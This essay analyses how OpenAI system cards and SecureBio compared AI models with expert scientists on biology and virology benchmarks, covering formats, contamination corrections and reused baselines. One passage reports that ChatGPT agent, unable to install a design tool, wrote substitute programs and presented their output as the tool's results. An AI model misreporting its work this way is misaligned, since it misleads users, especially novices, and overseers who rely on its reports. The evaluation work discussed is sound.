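On these questions, all the o1 models beat GPT-4o by at least 11 points, and the newer o1 models were only slightly ahead of o1-preview. The lead over GPT-4o was several times larger than on the multiple-choice set in September. This might be because written answers separate the models better than multiple choice does, but the questions and some of the model versions also differed. OpenAI gave no overall scores in the text, so a lead of 11 points could mean 20% against 9% or 80% against 69%.

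OpenAI treated the results as background because it marked each answer against a single ideal one. This is a weakness for troubleshooting questions, since two scientists might fix the same failed experiment in different ways, and a model that suggested a different but effective remedy could lose marks. Giving the questions to scientists who had not written them would have shown how often a competent person arrives at the ideal answer, and so how much a low score should count against a model. Without expert scores, the brainstorm can only rank models against one another.

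For deep research, OpenAI listed "tacit knowledge biology questions" among the tests it had run but did not show. For GPT-5, it added TroubleshootingBench, another written test of tacit knowledge, and this time collected expert scores.

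## Protocol troubleshooting: short written answers by models and PhD scientists

ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks that FutureHouse published in 2024. FutureHouse took common laboratory protocols, added errors or removed details, and asked how to fix them. o1-preview's score on the test fell sharply when OpenAI removed the answer options.

### ProtocolQA with options

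In its system card for o1-preview and o1-mini, OpenAI used the multiple-choice version as an early sign of whether the models could help in a wet lab, where people handle liquids and living samples. GPT-4o scored 57.4%. Without safety training, o1-mini scored 63.9% and o1-preview 74.5%. With safety training, o1-mini scored 67.6% and o1-preview 73.1%. The o1-preview figures came from a near-final version, and the final version scored 81%.

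OpenAI gave no human score alongside these scores, although FutureHouse had published one. Luca Righetti pointed this out in an October 2024 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. He wrote that FutureHouse's human experts scored about 79% with the help of Google, and concluded that o1-preview had done at least as well. Righetti's employer, Open Philanthropy, had funded the benchmark.

"About as well" is the safer reading, since a difference of two points on 108 questions is about two questions. The conditions also differed. The experts could search the internet, and Righetti could not tell whether o1-preview could. OpenAI's method of taking the most common of 32 answers probably favoured the model. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, an analysis of eight tests, gives a further reason for caution. It reports that ProtocolQA scores more than doubled across the models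 it covers, but does not list ProtocolQA among the three tests on which top models beat the experts without tools.

OpenAI reported a second LAB-Bench test in the same card, Cloning Scenarios, which has questions about multi-step experiments to copy and join pieces of DNA. According to Righetti, experts get about 60% of these questions right, need specialised software, and typically spend 10 to 60 minutes on each. o1-preview scored 39.4%, the same as GPT-4o. Righetti found it suspicious that four of OpenAI's five results were exactly 39.4%. But ties are not so surprising on a test of only 33 questions, where each was worth about three percentage points and 39.4% means 13 correct answers.

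By December 2024, OpenAI had stopped reporting Cloning Scenarios, the only one of the September tests of laboratory ability on which a model clearly trailed a published expert score. Later models have caught up on this test too. It is one of the three on which *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* reports that the top models outscore experts.

### The same questions without options

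To test the finished o1, OpenAI rewrote all 108 ProtocolQA questions to require short written answers. Each question contains a protocol with a serious error, describes what happened when someone followed it, and asks how to fix the protocol.

An invented classroom example shows the difference. Pupils can extract DNA from strawberries by mashing the fruit with water, salt and washing-up liquid, straining the mixture, and pouring cold alcohol on top. The DNA collects in white threads where the two liquids meet. Suppose the protocol wrongly calls for cold water instead of alcohol, and the respondent is told that no threads appeared. In a multiple-choice version, the options might be to mash the fruit for longer, leave out the salt, strain the mixture twice, or replace the cold water with cold alcohol. In the written version, the respondent sees only the protocol and the result, and has to think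 of the alcohol. Someone who has never done the experiment could still pick the alcohol from the list, perhaps because the other changes seem too small to matter, but would be much less likely to think of it unaided.

The written version is harder to mark. "Use alcohol" is clearly right and "mash for longer" is clearly wrong, but markers might disagree about "use a liquid in which DNA does not dissolve". If they accept an answer that suggests eight changes, only one of them correct, the test rewards long lists, which a model can produce more easily than a scientist. OpenAI did not explain in the cards who or what marked these answers, or how strictly.

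Because the format had changed, FutureHouse's 79% no longer applied, so OpenAI tested a new group of 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of wet-lab experience. Their median score was 42%. Their consensus score was 57% in the o1 card and 54% in later ones. Collecting new human scores makes this one of the better-founded comparisons in the series.

Lucky guesses explain little of the 37-point gap between the two human scores. If the original questions had four options each, a person who knew 72% of the answers and guessed blindly at the rest would score 79%, so guessing would account for about seven points. The rest could come from eliminating wrong options, recognising an explanation that the expert would not have thought of, strict marking, or differences between the two groups. FutureHouse's experts could use Google, while OpenAI did not say whether its 19 scientists could search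 the internet.

### Scores against the median scientist

The table shows what OpenAI reported in the text of its cards. Most of the exact model scores are in charts.

| Card | Result on the written questions | Against the 42% median |
|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | o1 and o1-preview 8 points above GPT-4o; o1 without safety training 6 points above | All below |
| Deep research, February 2025 | 28% with browsing and 27% without, for the versions with safety training | All below |
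| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | Helpful-only o3 with browsing, 43% | That version above, all others below |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Helpful-only ChatGPT agent with browsing highest; o3's result revised downwards | All below |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | ChatGPT agent with browsing still highest | All below |

o1's lead of eight points over GPT-4o does not show how well either model did. The deep research card helps a little. OpenAI wrote there that deep research scored highest, at 28%. If o1 was among the models in that comparison, it scored no more than 28%, and GPT-4o no more than about 20%.

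On the same assumption, the change of format lowered o1-preview's score more than the human score. Its final version had scored 81% with answer options and did about as well as o1 on the written questions, so it would have lost at least 53 points, while the human score fell by 37. This would mean that o1-preview had relied on the options more than the experts had. The comparison is rough because the two human scores are an average for one group and a median for another, and because it ignores the model's 32 attempts.

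Deep research's 14-point gap below the median scientist is harder to dismiss. It answered about 30 of the 108 questions correctly, or 28%, compared with about 45 for the median scientist. If the questions were a random sample from a larger pool, a score of 28% would have a margin of error of 8 to 9 points, so the gap is probably not due to which questions FutureHouse wrote. In the same card, OpenAI reported that deep research scored higher than most experts on the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge. That test also covers laboratory troubleshooting, and the model was well ahead of the typical specialist on it.

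Safety training did not lower the models' scores on this test. o1 scored slightly higher with it than without, and the deep research versions with safety training outscored the others. The protocols describe ordinary laboratory work, so they contain little that would trigger a refusal. The results also suggest that a version without refusals may not always show a model at its strongest, since some of the launched models' final training may improve their answers to harmless questions.

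### The o3 result and its correction

Helpful-only o3 with browsing was the first model to beat the median scientist, but only narrowly. It scored 43%, or about 46 correct answers out of 108, against about 45 for the median. OpenAI warned in the same card that people might have discussed the benchmark online, so contamination was possible even if the model could not look up the answers directly.

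OpenAI included browsing models in that card's ProtocolQA results, although it had left them out of the plot for a set of hacking challenges because models could find the solutions online. Three months later, in the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI corrected the 43% result, explaining that o3's score was now lower "as a result of further decontamination efforts". It gave the new score only in a chart, but wrote that every model was now below 42%. The April PDF still has the original claim, so anyone who cites only that document will report a model above the median scientist.

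OpenAI did not describe what the further efforts involved or how many answers they affected. Changing only a few answers could move o3 from just above the median to just below it. Suppose o3 answered 46 of the 108 questions correctly, but found four of the answers online and could not have solved those questions otherwise. Its score would fall to 42 out of 108, or 39%, if OpenAI counted those four as failures, and to 42 out of 104, or 40%, if OpenAI removed them.

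The hacking challenges show that contamination can have a much larger effect. When OpenAI removed attempts in which deep research had found hints or solutions online, the model's success rate fell from 56.8% to 39% on university-level challenges and from 29.6% to 17.7% on professional-level ones. After this correction, browsing gave no clear advantage. OpenAI did not publish a similar comparison for ProtocolQA.

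For deep research, OpenAI had instead inferred that contamination had little impact from the small difference between 28% with browsing and 27% without. That is reasonable evidence that the model didn't look up many answers, but it can't rule out contamination from training, which was the same in both cases. FutureHouse had published the multiple-choice questions in 2024, and a model that had learned the correct option would have an advantage on the written version whether or not it could browse.

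By August, OpenAI was describing its blocking and screening in more detail. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, flagged possible cheating in the browsing records, and people reviewed every flagged attempt. Reviewers can correct false alarms this way, but to catch cheating that the classifier missed, they would also have to check some of the attempts it passed. OpenAI did not report how often the classifier missed cheating.

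Browsing also creates a more basic problem: OpenAI describes the protocols as common and published, so the correct versions may well be online. A model that finds the original strawberry protocol only has to compare the two texts to see that someone has replaced the alcohol. That is a useful skill, but the score appears to measure a different one, reasoning from a failed result to its cause. OpenAI did not say whether the websites it blocked included the sources of the original protocols.

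The correction hardly changes an assessment of o3's ability, since a model one question above the median and a model two questions below it are about equally capable. But it shows that a statement such as "all models except one underperform the median" should carry little weight, because it omits the margin, which here was one question.

### BioLP-Bench and its expert average

In two of the cards, OpenAI reported results on another written test, BioLP-Bench, which Igor Ivanov created and which has 800 questions based on 11 laboratory protocols. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes the task as finding the mistake that would make an experiment fail while ignoring harmless changes. For example, the text of the strawberry protocol might replace the alcohol with water, which would ruin the experiment, and the sieve with a coffee filter, which would not. A language model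 marks the answers.

The published human average is 38.4%. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that its models fell slightly short of this "expert baseline". o1-preview scored 36%, and the two versions of o1 scored 33% to 34%. These scores were 13 to 16 points above GPT-4o's, which was therefore about 20%. By February, according to the deep research card, o3-mini and every later model had passed 38.4%.

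Ivanov has said, however, that the 38.4% the models exceeded was an average for graduate students. He used them because he could not afford PhD-level scientists like those who supplied the human scores for LAB-Bench. An advanced graduate student may know a technique better than a professor who last used it ten years ago, so the figure still has some value. But a reader of OpenAI's cards, most of which compare models with PhD scientists, would reasonably assume that "expert" meant a PhD scientist here too.

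Deep research therefore beat the human score on BioLP-Bench but was 14 points behind it on ProtocolQA. The people tested on BioLP-Bench were less experienced, which could explain part of this, since PhD scientists might have scored well above 38.4%. But deep research itself scored at least ten points higher on BioLP-Bench than on ProtocolQA, which the choice of human group cannot explain. The questions, the marking or the model's earlier exposure to the benchmark must have played a part.

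Ivanov had noticed a similar inconsistency between BioLP-Bench and the multiple-choice ProtocolQA. An older version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored close to GPT-4o on ProtocolQA (48% versus 53%) but less than half as high on BioLP-Bench (7.1% versus 17%). Ivanov concluded that the tests might not measure what people think they measure, and said nobody knew what caused the inconsistency.

Correcting for lucky guesses does not remove the difference. With four options, scores of 48% and 53% correspond to knowing about 31% and 37% of the answers, still a much smaller gap than on BioLP-Bench. Another possible cause is that Claude was more inclined to identify harmless changes as mistakes, which loses marks on BioLP-Bench but is impossible when a question lists its options. The two tests agree much better for o1-preview, which was roughly level with the human group on each. The model and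 the humans both scored about half as much on BioLP-Bench as on the multiple-choice ProtocolQA, as one would expect if BioLP-Bench were simply harder.

Scores on BioLP-Bench may also depend on who runs the test. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives 25.0% for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, and 12.5% to 17.7% for three other open models. It is surprising that a reasoning model from 2025 scored 11 points lower than OpenAI had reported for o1-preview. gpt-oss-120b may be weak at this task, but a different marking model or different instructions could also have lowered its score. For the same reason, the human average of 38.4% is comparable only with model scores that were marked equally strictly.

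BioLP-Bench is less precise than its 800 questions make it look, because they come from only 11 protocols, about 73 questions each, and a model that understands a technique will tend to do well on all the questions about it. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives a margin of error of about 3 points for gpt-oss-120b, which would be right for 800 unrelated questions. A correlation of only 0.1 between questions about the same protocol would make the 800 questions equivalent to about 98 unrelated ones. For predicting how a model would do on other protocols, the margin for a score of 36% would then be between 9 and 10 points. o1's small deficit in December and the later models' lead in February could both fall within that margin.

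OpenAI also seems to have had doubts about BioLP-Bench. In the deep research card, it called the written ProtocolQA "more diverse and verified" and said it included BioLP-Bench for context. It considered BioLP-Bench contaminated because the questions were public, though it noted that browsing changed deep research's score by only two points. OpenAI left BioLP-Bench out of the biology tests in the o3 and o4-mini card and in later cards, and did not explain why.

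Contamination and a narrow range of protocols are good reasons to drop a test, but the timing affected how the models appeared to compare with experts. OpenAI stopped reporting BioLP-Bench just after its models passed the human score and kept ProtocolQA, on which nearly all of them were still behind. From April until August 2025, the cards' only written troubleshooting test was therefore one on which the models looked weaker than experts.

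### TroubleshootingBench

The GPT-5 card introduced TroubleshootingBench, which avoids several of these problems. OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering to write down protocols they had personally used. Each protocol had to list precise steps, equipment and reagents (the substances used in an experiment). A protocol adapted from a publication had to differ significantly from it in at least several steps. This makes a model much less likely to find the correct version online and compare the texts.

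The scientists then wrote three questions for each protocol, each introducing an error and describing the failed result. The errors are subtler than ProtocolQA's, which OpenAI calls "egregious". OpenAI gives the example of poor homogenisation, which means failing to break a sample up into an even mixture. In a strawberry version, the protocol would be correct, but the pupil would mash the fruit for only a few seconds, so few threads would appear. Reading the protocol would not reveal the fault, so the respondent would have to know that lumps of fruit keep most of their DNA inside, and suspect the mashing.

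After review by other experts, OpenAI had 156 questions about 52 protocols, far fewer questions than BioLP-Bench but many more protocols. With the same weak correlation of 0.1 between questions about one protocol, the 156 questions provide about as much information as 130 unrelated ones, more than BioLP-Bench's 800 provide. For measuring general laboratory knowledge, a new protocol therefore adds more than another question about an old one.

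Twelve PhD experts who had not written the questions took the test. OpenAI reported their 80th percentile score, 36.4%, and used it as an "indicative threshold" for models. In a group of 12, that is close to the third-best score. OpenAI did not report the median in the text, but it cannot be higher than 36.4%, so the typical expert scored lower on this test than the typical expert in the other group did on ProtocolQA.

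GPT-5's reasoning model scored highest of the models tested, one percentage point above o3. On a 156-question test, that is a difference of only one or two questions, so the two models effectively tied, although OpenAI released them nearly four months apart.

OpenAI gave the scores only in a chart and did not say in the text whether GPT-5, o3 or any other model passed the 36.4% threshold. For the other tests with expert baselines in the same section, it said whether the models scored above or below the experts. The omission is odd because this test was the newest, the least open to contamination, and the only one with an explicit threshold. The text implies that if GPT-5 fell short of the threshold, so did every other model on the chart, and that if GPT-5 passed by more than a point, so did o3, which OpenAI had released without treating it as High.

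Four out of five experts got roughly 60% or more of the questions wrong, which could have several explanations. The questions may be very hard, as OpenAI intended. Many of the protocols may also have come from outside the experts' own fields, and a virologist wouldn't necessarily know how a protein engineer's experiment goes wrong. Or the answer key may accept only one cause where two or three would be reasonable. For example, few pupils who got a poor yield of DNA from strawberries could be sure whether the mashing, the washing-up liquid or the alcohol was to blame.

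Review by other experts should have removed the worst of these ambiguous questions, but OpenAI did not say that anyone had carried out the faulty versions to confirm the described results. If the question writers described what they expected to happen, the answer key is based on experienced judgement rather than observation, and an expert who disagrees with it may sometimes be right. Such ambiguity lowers everyone's score and makes a threshold of 36.4% hard to interpret, since some of the remaining 63.6% might be impossible for anyone to score.

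### What a change of format does

Removing the answer options from ProtocolQA was sensible. A model at 81% can gain at most 19 more points, and probably fewer, because answer keys contain mistakes. Righetti noted that only 74% of the questions in GPQA, a demanding science test, had uncontroversially correct answers. Deep research scored 28% on the written version, which left plenty of room to improve, so progress could be measured that hardly showed up on the multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge.

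Newer biology tests have also moved from answer keys to free responses, according to *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from requests that scientists send to AI agents. LABBench2, the successor to LAB-Bench, has free-response tasks in more realistic settings. BenchBench-Protocol, from the software company Benchling, takes its tasks from edits that scientists made to published protocols instead of using invented errors. The drawback, according to *K-Bench*, is the loss of a clean answer key.

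Switching from multiple choice to a harder written test also changed how o1-preview compared with experts. It matched them on the multiple-choice test in September 2024 but did worse than them on the written test in December. OpenAI's system cards report both model scores but give a human score only for the written test, so they contain only the comparison in which the models do worse. Readers need Righetti's post or FutureHouse's original results to find the comparison in which o1-preview matched experts.

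*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* puts the results on a common scale by subtracting the expert score from the model's and dividing by the distance between the expert score and 100%. A result of 0 means parity and 1 means a perfect score. For o1-preview on the multiple-choice version, this gives (81 − 79)/(100 − 79), or about 0.10. For deep research on the written version, it gives (28 − 42)/(100 − 42), or about −0.24. Deep research was the later model and the best of those tested, but it trailed the experts by much more than o1-preview had led them.

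OpenAI compared models with the median expert score on ProtocolQA (42%), but when it added TroubleshootingBench, it used the 80th percentile (36.4%). The 80th percentile is a more demanding standard, but the score is lower because the questions are harder. A model that scored 38% on both tests would be below the median expert on ProtocolQA and above at least 80% of experts on TroubleshootingBench. Only a comparison that uses the same percentile on both tests could show whether models had moved closer to experts.

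The better format for measuring risk depends on how a novice would use the model. A novice with a failed experiment would probably describe the problem and ask what went wrong, which resembles the written test. The lower written scores would then be the relevant ones, and even these may be too high if the novice leaves out an important detail. But the novice could also ask the model to list ten possible causes and then have it choose the most likely one, which makes the task more like multiple choice.

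Suppose a model lists ten plausible causes, the true cause is on the list with probability *p*, and the model then picks it out 81% of the time, as o1-preview did with FutureHouse's options. The overall success rate is 0.81*p*, which exceeds the median scientist's 42% whenever *p* is above about 0.52. The 81% is probably optimistic, since choosing from ten plausible causes is harder than choosing from a short list that a question writer prepared. OpenAI did not report testing its models in this way. Until someone does, a model's score on a single written answer is weak evidence of how much help it could give over a longer conversation.

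## Virology questions and SecureBio's outside tests

Nearly every model from o1 to GPT-5 scored below the median scientist on the written ProtocolQA questions, but every model, even GPT-4o, scored above the human baseline on the virology questions in the same system cards. SecureBio supplied the 350 virology questions, many of which combine text with an image.

In April 2025, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions. OpenAI had been using its set of 350 questions since December 2024, so that set is probably an earlier selection from the same collection. OpenAI still reported 350 questions in August 2025 and has not explained the difference.

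### How SecureBio wrote the questions and tested virologists

According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists submitted more than 500 questions based on problems from their own laboratory work. SecureBio required them to have at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and they averaged almost six. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. People without expertise then tried to answer the questions by searching the web, and SecureBio dropped the ones they could answer. Of the 322 questions that remained, 221 include an image and the rest are text only.

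The test covers virology methods that could be misused, along with closely related ones. Researchers routinely use these methods for beneficial work. SecureBio left out general laboratory methods and a small amount of material it considered too hazardous.

To get a human score, SecureBio gave each virologist questions matched to their stated areas of expertise. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that none of them had written or reviewed the questions they received, and *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that they had internet access. The virologists averaged 22.1%, while o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of them on the questions they were given.

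Matching the questions to each virologist's expertise tests human ability more fairly than asking a specialist about the whole field. It also makes the results for older models more surprising. AI Frontiers reports that GPT-4o did better than 53% of the virologists and o1 better than 89%. Bryce Cai of SecureBio likewise said that GPT-4o matched the median virologist in their narrow area of expertise (Cai, 2025, in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*).

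Specialists got almost four-fifths of the questions in their own field wrong. SecureBio points out that each answer represents a consensus among a few virologists, and it found that individuals were worse than expected at identifying that consensus. Models were surprisingly good at it, perhaps because they learned from the writing of many specialists. If so, a high score shows that a model can predict what a small panel of virologists would agree on. The panel's answer is usually good advice, but it can be wrong. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and began to consider how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard.

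The test also measures only a single question and answer, as Cai noted. A virologist whose colleague describes a failed experiment would normally ask for more details before answering, and the test does not allow that.

### Single-answer scores and the 40% baseline

Until July 2025, OpenAI reported scores on a single-choice version of the test. The table shows the scores and human baselines that it gave in the text of its system cards.

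| Card | Model scores | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | o1 59% | None |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | o3-mini 53% | SecureBio's average human score, no figure |
| Deep research, February 2025 | 62% without safety training, 55% with it, both with browsing | Average human score, no figure |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | GPT-4.5 56% | Average human score, 40% |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | No figures | Average human score, 40% |
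| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | No figures; no higher than earlier models | Average human score, 40% |

OpenAI's o1 system card therefore gives the model's score of 59% but not people's scores. The 40% figure first appears in the text of OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, nearly three months later.

OpenAI did not define "average human". In the o3-mini card, OpenAI attributed the score to SecureBio, which tested virologists, so the phrase probably refers to specialists, not the general public. OpenAI also did not state whether these people answered questions matched to their specialties.

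From April, OpenAI wrote that all models, including GPT-4o, scored above the 40% baseline. It reported that o1 was 18 points ahead of GPT-4o, deep research 21 and GPT-4.5 15, and each of these differences implies that GPT-4o scored 41%. GPT-4o therefore beat the human average by about one point, or three or four questions out of 350. The later models' leads of 13 to 22 points over that average are much too large to be due to chance in which questions SecureBio chose.

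On the virology questions, deep research scored seven points lower with safety training than without it, though safety training had not lowered its score on ProtocolQA. OpenAI did not give a reason, but the released version may have refused some of the virology questions because they are closer to dangerous subjects than ProtocolQA's. OpenAI considered the virology set uncontaminated because it was unpublished, and concluded that browsing helped deep research by finding useful background, not the answers themselves.

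### Questions with several correct options

In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI followed SecureBio's recommendation and adopted the version of the virology questions with several correct options, all of which the respondent has to mark. OpenAI reported that all models exceeded a "median domain expert baseline of 22.1%".

The strawberry experiment shows why scores fall. Suppose a pupil gets very few threads of DNA, and the options are to mash the fruit for longer, chill the alcohol, leave out the salt, strain the mixture twice, or use a taller glass. A respondent who knows only about mashing gets the question right if that is the only correct option, but wrong if chilling the alcohol is also correct. A blind guess succeeds 20% of the time when one of the five options is correct, but about 3% of the time when any combination could be correct, because there are then 31 possible answers.

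This scoring also enlarges differences between respondents. If someone judges each of *k* options correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, they get the whole question right with probability *q*^*k*. With five options, a person who judges 74% of them correctly scores about 22%, and a model that judges 84% correctly scores about 42%, which are roughly the scores of the experts and o3. The number of options and the independence are assumptions, but they illustrate how one respondent can score almost twice as high as another without knowing almost twice as much.

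A model's score could drop from 59% to 40% after the change of format without the model getting any worse, because the human score also fell, from 40% to 22.1%. It is safer to compare how models rank against humans. GPT-4o was level with the average human on the single-answer version and close to the median virologist on the newer one, so the change did not obviously favour models or humans.

OpenAI called the 22.1% figure a median, but SecureBio had published it as an average. OpenAI probably used the wrong label, although the mean and median could be equal. OpenAI also set the figure beside scores on 350 questions, while SecureBio had obtained it from its 322 questions.

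### Hard and control questions for ChatGPT agent

SecureBio also tested some OpenAI models itself. For ChatGPT agent, eight SecureBio team members entered questions by hand in the chat interface. They did not run the full tests. According to OpenAI's July 2025 system card, they chose two kinds of questions to see whether the agent could answer ones that o3 could not. o3 had answered the "hard" questions correctly in at most three of ten attempts, and had always answered the "control" questions correctly. At least one human expert had answered each question correctly.

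SecureBio selected 15 hard questions and 10 control questions from the Virology Capabilities Test. The agent answered the control questions correctly and failed the hard ones, much as o3 had.

The agent's 10 correct answers out of 25, or 40%, can't be compared with the experts' 22% or with o3's result on the full test, because the percentage depends on the mix of questions that SecureBio chose. With only five hard questions, the same performance would have been 10 out of 15, or 67%. The only comparison the exercise supports is whether the agent gained or lost anything relative to o3. The results also show that the models outperform experts only on average, since at least one expert could answer each of the 15 questions the agent missed.

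SecureBio took five hard and five control questions from each of two unpublished tests built in the same way. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work with high-risk pathogens that infect people, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers general laboratory methods. The agent seemed to change during testing. It had been searching, reasoning and running code over many steps, but began to answer after a single short step, often of about 15 seconds. It scored lower than o3 on these questions, but there is no way to separate the agent's ability from the effect of the change.

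The one clear gain was on World-Class Biology, a test of rare knowledge that SecureBio collected from very experienced biologists. SecureBio picked ten questions that depended mainly on searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. A model with o3's 15% chance on each question would get four or more right about one time in twenty, so the improvement is probably real, but the sample is very small and the questions suited a system built to search.

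Less structured tests had similar results. Two SecureBio virologists spent about ten hours questioning the agent and found that it cited sources more accurately than earlier models and could handle several related requests at once. But when the agent failed to install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's results, which an expert might notice but a novice probably would not.

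### SecureBio's scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5

For GPT-5, SecureBio ran the full tests ten times each. The table gives the main results from the OpenAI card.

| Test | Experts | GPT-5 | GPT-5 helpful-only | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.6% | 41.4% | 37.7% | 42.0% |
| Virology, text-only questions | None | 46.0% | 40.6% | 44.8% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 30.8% | 53.7% | 42.9% | 58.3% |
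| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.4% | 48.0% | 48.2% | 49.2% |
| World Class Biology | None | 47.6% | 46.6% | 44.1% |

GPT-5 and o3 were effectively tied on the virology test, and both were almost 20 points ahead of the experts. The lead was about as large on molecular biology, and larger on human pathogens. SecureBio had again given each expert individually tailored questions.

On the human pathogens test, the helpful-only version of GPT-5, which does not refuse requests, scored almost 11 points lower than the ordinary version. A helpful-only version of o3 scored 12 points lower than ordinary o3. SecureBio found that refusals were rare or absent on these tests, so removing them offered little benefit.

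The card gives no expert score for World Class Biology, the SecureBio test whose format is closest to written ProtocolQA. It is the only one of these tests with written answers, which examiners mark against a list of points that an answer must or must not contain. A single average expert score might not have meant much, since SecureBio designed each question so that only a small number of scientists could answer it.

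The ordinary GPT-5 refused every request on the computer-based tasks in SecureBio's ABC-Bench. The helpful-only version did much better overall than experienced people, but it scored 0.15 on a task that required code for a laboratory robot, while the human baseline and o3 both scored 0.22.

SecureBio revised the human comparison in April 2026, when it assessed a pre-release version of GPT-5.5. It reported that the model scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than any virologist who had taken it. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done this before. GPT-5.5 also beat every expert on the human pathogens test, with 64.7%, and on the molecular biology test, with 56.2%. Earlier OpenAI models had already beaten every expert on those two tests.

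The assessment included the expert comparison for World Class Biology that the GPT-5 card had lacked. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%, higher than every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. SecureBio still described the model as outperforming all the experts, which is reasonable because someone who happens to know two answers can easily score 100%. Experts often answered only part of a test, which makes some individual scores high by luck, so outscoring every expert is a stricter standard than outscoring their average.

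Images do not seem to explain the experts' low scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another AI model, gives an expert score of 21.1% for text-only questions, close to the score for the whole test. It describes the full test as having 279 questions, not 322, so the two expert scores may come from slightly different sets. OpenAI still uses the version with several correct options. In *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, its card for a later model, that was the only biological test on which the new model scored below GPT-5.5.

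### Why models lead on virology but not on ProtocolQA

The virology test shows answer options and the written ProtocolQA does not. This is the most obvious explanation for the different results, but it fits the older models better than o3. The older models' scores dropped sharply when OpenAI removed the options. o3 scored below the median scientist on the written version, but it had no lead on the original multiple-choice version either, where it scored 78% and experts averaged 79%, according to AI Frontiers. If the options were the main reason for o3's lead on virology, it should have had a clear lead on multiple-choice ProtocolQA too.

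The tests' subject matter does not explain the difference either. SecureBio's molecular biology test covers general laboratory methods, as ProtocolQA does, yet o3 outscored the experts on it by about 17 points. The models' advantage seems tied to how SecureBio builds its tests.

Scoring explains part of this, because requiring a respondent to judge every option correctly turns a moderate advantage into a large one. But this scoring changes the size of a gap much more than it changes who is ahead, so it can't explain how o3 beat 94% of virologists when the model could not clearly beat the median scientist on ProtocolQA.

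The kind of knowledge tested probably matters more. ProtocolQA adds serious errors to common published protocols, so a scientist with good general training has a fair chance of finding them. SecureBio's contributors wrote about narrow problems from their own experience. A virologist who has spent six years on one family of viruses may have no experience with a method nominally within the same speciality, while a model can draw on publications from hundreds of laboratories. Matching the questions to each person's declared expertise reduces this disadvantage but doesn't remove it.

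The people and conditions also differed. The ProtocolQA scientists all had PhDs. SecureBio required its question writers to have at least one year of graduate research, and if it used the same minimum for the people it tested, some of them may have been less experienced. OpenAI's cards and SecureBio's post give no time limits for either group. A scientist who spends five minutes on a question will miss things they would notice in an hour, and a model does not get tired or bored. Internet access was probably less important, because SecureBio had removed the questions that a web search could answer.

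SecureBio's questions can also be answered in writing, without multiple-choice options. If the same virologists and models answered both versions, we could see how much of the models' lead depends on the format. Giving one group of experts both the virology test and ProtocolQA would show how much depends on who the experts are.

### One expert or several

All of SecureBio's expert scores come from individuals, but researchers often take a difficult problem to several colleagues. In March 2025, the funder Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $37,000 for SecureBio to measure how a group of experts performs on the virology test (Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025)). A year later, SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 still compared the model with individuals.

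A group might do much better. Suppose again that a question has five options and that each expert judges an option correctly 74% of the time. If five such experts vote on each option and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 89% of the time, and the group gets the whole question right about 54% of the time, well above o3's 42% and slightly above GPT-5.5's 52%. Real experts share training and habits, so their mistakes would overlap and the group would gain less. But the answer key is itself a consensus of virologists, so a panel should reproduce it better than one person would.

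## How the expert scores were obtained and reused across cards

SecureBio compared models with individual virologists. OpenAI also compared its models with the pooled answers of groups of experts, and it reused the same few groups' scores across its system cards. It published seven cards in the eight months from the finished o1 to GPT-5. Across all seven, the text contains only ten different expert scores for the biology tests that OpenAI ran itself.

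### The scores in each card

The table lists those ten scores and adds the March 2026 card for GPT-5.4. It leaves out the paired comparisons of planning answers, which measured how often judges preferred the model and have no expert score.

| Card | Tacit knowledge | Written ProtocolQA | BioLP-Bench | Virology | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | Median 57%, consensus 80% | Median 42%, consensus 57% | Average 38.4% | None | Not used |
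| o3-mini, January 2025 | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Median 42%, consensus 54% | 38.4% | Average, no figure | Not used |
| Deep research, February 2025 | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Median 42%, consensus 54% | 38.4% | Average, no figure | Not used |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Median 42%, consensus 54% | 38.4% | Average 40% | Not used |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Median 42%, consensus 54% | Not used | Average 40% | Not used |
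| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Median 42%, consensus 54% | Not used | Average 40% | Not used |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Median 42%, consensus 54% | Not used | "Median" 22.1% | 80th percentile 36.4% |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Consensus 80% | Consensus 54% | Not used | "Median" 22.1% | 80th percentile 36.4% |

The 42% median for ProtocolQA appears in seven cards, but it comes from one measurement of 19 scientists. If they were weaker or stronger than most, every comparison with that median has the same error.

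OpenAI gave two expert scores for the virology questions in the GPT-5 card. The score is 22.1% in the results of OpenAI's own run and 22.6% in SecureBio's table a few pages later. SecureBio may have tested more people or revised some answers in between. OpenAI did not comment on the difference, which is too small to affect any comparison.

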